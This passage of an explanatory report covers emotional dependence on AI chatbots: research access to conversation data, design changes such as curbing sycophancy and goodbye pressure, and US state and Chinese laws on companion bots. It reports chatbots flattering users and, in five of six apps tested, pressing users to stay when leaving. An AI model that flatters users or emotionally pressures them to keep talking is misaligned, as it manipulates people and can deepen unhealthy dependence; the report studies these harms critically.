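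The Oxford group studied how people feel while using Claude. In its early results, users were more positive when Claude's replies were warmer, but this may be because cheerful users draw warmer replies. In its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), Anthropic says it had not validated the tool's labels for users' emotions. It withheld the results of one of the Oxford group's questions because faulty wording had probably produced misleading descriptions. It also warns that if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one even where nothing went wrong, and it advises against using the resulting categories to estimate how common a harm is.

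The pilot's main limitation for studying slow harm is that each group received a separate sample from a fixed period in April and May, and could not follow individuals or learn about their lives. Following people over time would make them easier to identify. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and failed, but that does not show that year-long records would be equally safe. Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive to run. It hopes to expand the programme but has not yet decided whether it can.

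European law may soon give researchers a right to some of OpenAI's data. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission placed ChatGPT under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce risks that include harm to users' mental wellbeing, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Researchers who pass official vetting will be able to request data to study these risks and whether OpenAI's measures against them work.

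It is unclear how much this will reveal about private conversations. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, say it is not yet known whether the chat function will be designated separately. They argue that the risk assessment could still cover it as a system related to search. Unvetted researchers will have a right only to publicly accessible data, which is unlikely to help much because most conversations are private.

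The Center for Humane Technology wants companies to build a shared system for answering researchers' questions. It cites Sentinel, a US drug-safety system in which hospitals and insurers keep their health records and return only the answers to researchers' queries. A similar system for chatbots could let researchers compare companies without gathering everyone's conversations in one place. To detect harm that develops slowly, it would also have to follow the same users over time and include data on their wellbeing, which companies would need users' consent to collect.

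## What can designers and lawmakers do, and at what cost?

A company can change how its chatbot treats everyone without first finding out which users are dependent. Several such changes have few drawbacks, but others take away things that users value. Researchers have tested only some of these changes.

### Changes to the chatbot

Developers can make a chatbot less affirming by training or instructing it to withhold judgment on a quarrel when it has heard only one side, and to ask what the other person might say. This measure is among the best supported. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, a neutral chatbot left people slightly more satisfied with their social lives than a sycophantic one did.

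A chatbot can affirm users less and still be warm. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who used a cold chatbot were no better off after a month than people who used a warm one, so a curt assistant would probably make conversations less pleasant without helping users. Ruth needs a kind reply that also asks what her sister said. The drawback for the company is that many users prefer a chatbot that agrees with them.

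Shi and colleagues want chatbots to prompt users from time to time to share a concern with a friend, a relative or a mental health professional. The prompt is meant to break the habit of always turning to the chatbot first, before users lose touch with their friends. The Flourish app gives similar encouragement, but its trial tested the whole app and can't show what the encouragement did by itself. A prompt like this can also only work for users who have someone to call, and it could hurt a person who has just explained that they have nobody.

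A break reminder appears after a set period of continuous use. It could help someone who has lost track of time, but it does nothing about a habit of short sessions. Someone who talks to a chatbot for 50 minutes every evening spends about 300 hours a year on it and never reaches the three-hour mark that several American states use. A designer could base reminders on weekly hours instead. The trials by Fang, Kirk and Ibrahim and their colleagues did not vary reminders, so they don't show whether either version works.

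Shi and colleagues would also cap what a chatbot remembers from one emotional conversation to the next, because they think memory builds familiarity and speeds up attachment. The trial evidence offers little support for this, since memory made no difference to users' emotional or social health in Kirk and colleagues' experiment. A cap would also make a widow explain her husband's death again every evening, and a chatbot without memory can't detect that a user has complained about the same friend ten times.

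The simplest change is to stop chatbots from pressuring users to stay when they try to leave, since the chatbot only has to say goodbye back. De Freitas and colleagues' experiment shows that people then leave sooner, but it doesn't show that they are better off. Users lose almost nothing from this change, though, so a company hardly needs proof of benefit before making it.

But the pleading may return if the company still counts long conversations as a success. Shi and colleagues therefore want regulators to separate emotional support from measures of engagement such as time spent, number of messages and return visits. A team could then not choose one version of a chatbot over another because lonely users talked to it for longer. Other incentives would remain, since users' ratings and the example answers used in training can also favour flattery. Outsiders can't see which measures a company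 uses, so a regulator would need the company's internal records. Companies that rely on subscriptions or advertising would probably lose some income.

Companies have so far acted on parts of this list. Anthropic has reduced sycophancy in a newer model, and OpenAI looks out for exclusive attachment. But five of the six companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested in 2025 still pressed some users to stay.

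### American laws mostly protect children and people in crisis

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) has applied to companion chatbots since 1 January 2026. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would be misled, and must have a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the user is talking to AI, remind them to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

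None of these duties concerns emotional dependence in adults. An earlier draft of the bill came closer to addressing it. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, that draft would have required operators to take reasonable steps against engagement-maximising strategies that manipulate users emotionally. The legislature dropped this requirement before passing the bill.

California legislated on the subject again in 2026, but only for children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September, and most of its duties start on 1 July 2027. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators that allow children to use their chatbots to turn off push notifications and memory between conversations by default. The defaults also limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change any of these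 settings. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, discouraging breaks, claiming a special understanding of the child, or using praise "disproportionate to the context".

These duties address everyday harm directly, but the enforcement provisions target more serious harm. The required risk assessments cover psychological harm only if it is severe, and a child who sues over emotional harm must show serious emotional distress. A fifteen-year-old who gradually stops confiding in friends would probably meet neither test. SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, six months before the new duties start. Read literally, the text leaves California without a required break reminder for children during those six months.

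New York's first companion law has applied since 5 November 2025, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). It requires a crisis protocol and a notice telling users of every age that they are not communicating with a human. The notice is required at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. The full text, in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), sets penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

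A second New York law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, goes much further for minors. From 1 January 2027, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) prohibits operators from giving minors a chatbot that flatters them, implies a personal relationship, offers personal opinions or asks unprompted questions about their feelings. The chatbot also may not use anything about a minor's health, wellbeing or personal life that it learned in an earlier session or more than twelve hours ago.

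That last rule could make chatbots less safe. If a girl tells a chatbot on Monday that she has stopped eating, the text appears to forbid the chatbot from using that information when she asks for a diet plan on Tuesday. California's law avoids this problem by exempting information needed to keep the child safe. New York's attorney general can issue rules to carry out the state's law and may be able to clarify this point.

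Washington and Oregon have also passed laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. Both restrict the tactics that De Freitas and colleagues recorded when users said goodbye, but only for minors. Washington's list of banned tactics is longer, according to *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026). It includes prompting minors to come back for emotional support, promoting isolation from family or friends, and asking for purchases to keep the relationship going.

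| Law | Start | Duties towards all users | Additional duties towards minors that bear on dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | AI notice if users could be misled; crisis protocol | Break reminder every three hours |
| California SB 1119 | Mostly 1 July 2027 | Age check, or children's protections for everyone | Memory off and time limits by default; measures against flattery and encouraging reliance |
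| New York, first law | 5 November 2025 | AI notice at the start and every three hours; crisis protocol | None |
| New York, second law | 1 January 2027 | Age check before offering restricted features | No flattery, simulated relationship or use of earlier confidences |
| Washington HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | AI notice at the start and every three hours; crisis protocol | Hourly AI notice; measures against manipulative engagement |
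| Oregon SB 1546 | 1 January 2027 | AI notice if users could be misled; crisis protocol | Break reminder every three hours; measures against guilt at goodbye and rewards for engagement |
| China's interim measures | 15 July 2026 | No inducing dependence; reminders; easy exit; crisis intervention | No virtual partners or relatives; time limits |

Other states have followed the same pattern. Eleven had passed chatbot laws by June 2026, according to Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws*. Tech Policy Press' *What 12 State Companion Bot Laws Demand of AI Providers* reports that duties to prevent manipulation and dependency mostly apply only when a provider knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor. Adults typically get a notice that they are talking to a machine. Seven states require this notice every three hours for adults as well as children, according to MultiState's *Trends in State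 AI Companion Chatbot Laws*. But the people in most studies of dependence already knew they were talking to a machine, so reminders are unlikely to change much.

### China regulates dependence in adults too

China's Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that simulate a person's personality and way of communicating to provide ongoing emotional interaction. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins' guide, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers may not cater excessively to users, induce emotional dependence, damage users' real relationships or design a service to replace real social interaction. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not continue the conversation to keep them there.

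Providers must display a pop-up reminder that the content comes from AI if a user shows signs of excessive dependence. The guide lists a further reminder, after every two consecutive hours of use, among the duties towards such users, but Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) describes it as mandatory for any use beyond two hours. A user who spends three hours a night on an app without showing other signs of dependence would get this reminder only under Xinhua's description.

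These rules fit Ruth's situation much better than any of the American ones, but they leave a lot to interpretation. A provider has to decide when catering to users becomes excessive and what dependence looks like in a transcript, although researchers still struggle to detect it reliably. *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (杨, 2026) describes Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher who has spoken to her smart speaker every day for two years, asking about the weather and thanking it for the answer. A program that counts days of use might flag her, though nothing in this suggests that she is worse off.

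The fines are small for a large company. The fine for serious violations, or for refusing to correct violations, is 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), and up to twice that if someone's life or health is harmed. The authorities can also order a provider to stop the service, which is probably the greater threat. Providers must submit a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must include how long people use the service, so the regulator will at least have figures that most governments lack.

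### Should the rules cover general-purpose assistants?

Shi and colleagues criticise SB 243 for focusing on platforms built for companionship, because people often end up confiding in assistants they first used for practical help. They want the law to clearly cover ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and to define its scope by what a system does rather than what its makers intended.

SB 243 already goes some way towards this. It defines a companion chatbot as one "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and of sustaining a relationship over several interactions. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but people use the large assistants for more than that. The new Californian law shares this definition, and in *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect the definition to include some general-purpose chatbots. New York's first law is narrower. It covers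 only companions that remember users, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a personal dialogue, and it exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency or research. The state's second law covers almost any chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive replies.

The Chinese rules exclude work assistants and question-and-answer services as long as they involve no ongoing emotional interaction. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) had asked whether the draft rules would apply only to companion chatbots or to virtually all chatbots. The final exclusions help, but they leave unclear whether the rules apply when someone starts telling a work assistant about their marriage.

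Widening the scope of SB 243 would achieve little by itself. If it clearly applied to Ruth's assistant, she would gain a crisis protocol she does not need and perhaps a notice telling her something she knows. Shi and colleagues recognise this, and propose that regulators look at how a person's use changes over months instead of at single conversations. New users would learn at the start that the chatbot may become a source of emotional support and may reduce their preference for human company. Another notice would appear whenever a conversation moved from a task to emotional support.

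The second notice would often be wrong. Shi and colleagues put emotional support at about 3% of interactions with general-purpose assistants. Suppose a detector catches 90% of those conversations and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In 1,000 conversations, it would correctly flag 27 and wrongly flag about 49, so nearly two in three notices would be mistaken. The correct notices would appear just as someone had begun to talk about something painful. That person might take the notice as a hint to stop, and not everyone who stopped would tell a friend instead.

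Their other main proposal is that independent auditors examine whether heavy emotional use is associated with less human contact and more loneliness across the population, and that companies publish the results. This would give outsiders much better data than they have now. The data would still be correlational, so audits would be more informative if they included randomised tests of individual features.

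### Objections

Many people object that adults should be free to choose a chatbot that flatters them, just as they are free to read romantic novels or keep a friend who always agrees. The American laws largely respect this by reserving their strictest rules for minors, but a company can only treat adults differently if it knows which users are adults. *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) raises the concern that adults will have to pass age checks to keep features the law restricts for children. In California, an operator that does not determine users' ages must give everyone the children's protections, including the two-hour daily limit.

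People often confide in a chatbot because it is anonymous, and age checks can discourage them from doing so. California's proposed standards permit facial analysis, government identification and cryptographic methods that reveal only whether someone is a minor. They reject a user's own statement of age. New York requires companies to delete the information immediately after the check, with limited exceptions. Until the attorney general's rules are in place, companies must also offer at least one method that needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous. These requirements reduce that risk, but a man who wants to talk about his drinking may still close the app when it asks to scan his face.

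Restrictions can also remove support from people who have little else. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) acknowledges that companion chatbots may offer benefits such as accessible emotional support. In 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter Californian bill on children's chatbots. In his veto message, reproduced by the California Legislature, he supported the bill's aim but objected to "such broad restrictions on the use of conversational AI tools".

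Companies may respond to a strict rule by withdrawing a feature. Xinhua reported that Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao announced they were suspending their AI agent features around the time the Chinese rules took effect, but it did not give their reasons. Users who are attached to a chatbot can grieve when a company changes it, so a law meant to reduce dependence could hurt the most dependent people first. China requires providers to give notice, where possible, before they end a service. Lawmakers elsewhere could add a transition period to give users time to save their conversations and find other support.

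Vague bans can also discourage honest praise. New York prohibits "flattery or sycophancy" towards minors without saying how these differ from encouragement. If a fourteen-year-old shows a chatbot her first poem, a cautious company may want the chatbot to withhold praise rather than risk a penalty of up to $25,000. California's wording leaves more room for honest compliments because it allows praise in proportion to the context. Laws that restrict what a chatbot may express can also conflict with US constitutional protection of speech, a risk Gluck sees in Oregon's ban on simulated emotional dependence.

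Finally, opponents can point out that month-long trials have found almost no average harm. Lawmakers know that the evidence is incomplete. An analysis for the California State Senate describes the full effects of turning to AI instead of other people as "unknown". In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this kind of problem an evidence dilemma. If governments act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, people may be harmed in the meantime.

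Banning chatbots from guilt-tripping people who want to leave takes so little away from users that weak evidence is enough to justify it, for adults as well as children. Compulsory forgetting, daily limits for adults and age checks take away more, so they should need better evidence. Adam's Law may eventually produce some, because it will require independent auditors to document how operators tested whether their protective measures work. The first audits are due by 1 January 2029 for chatbots already on the market. But companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032, and the public will see only a high-level summary of each report.
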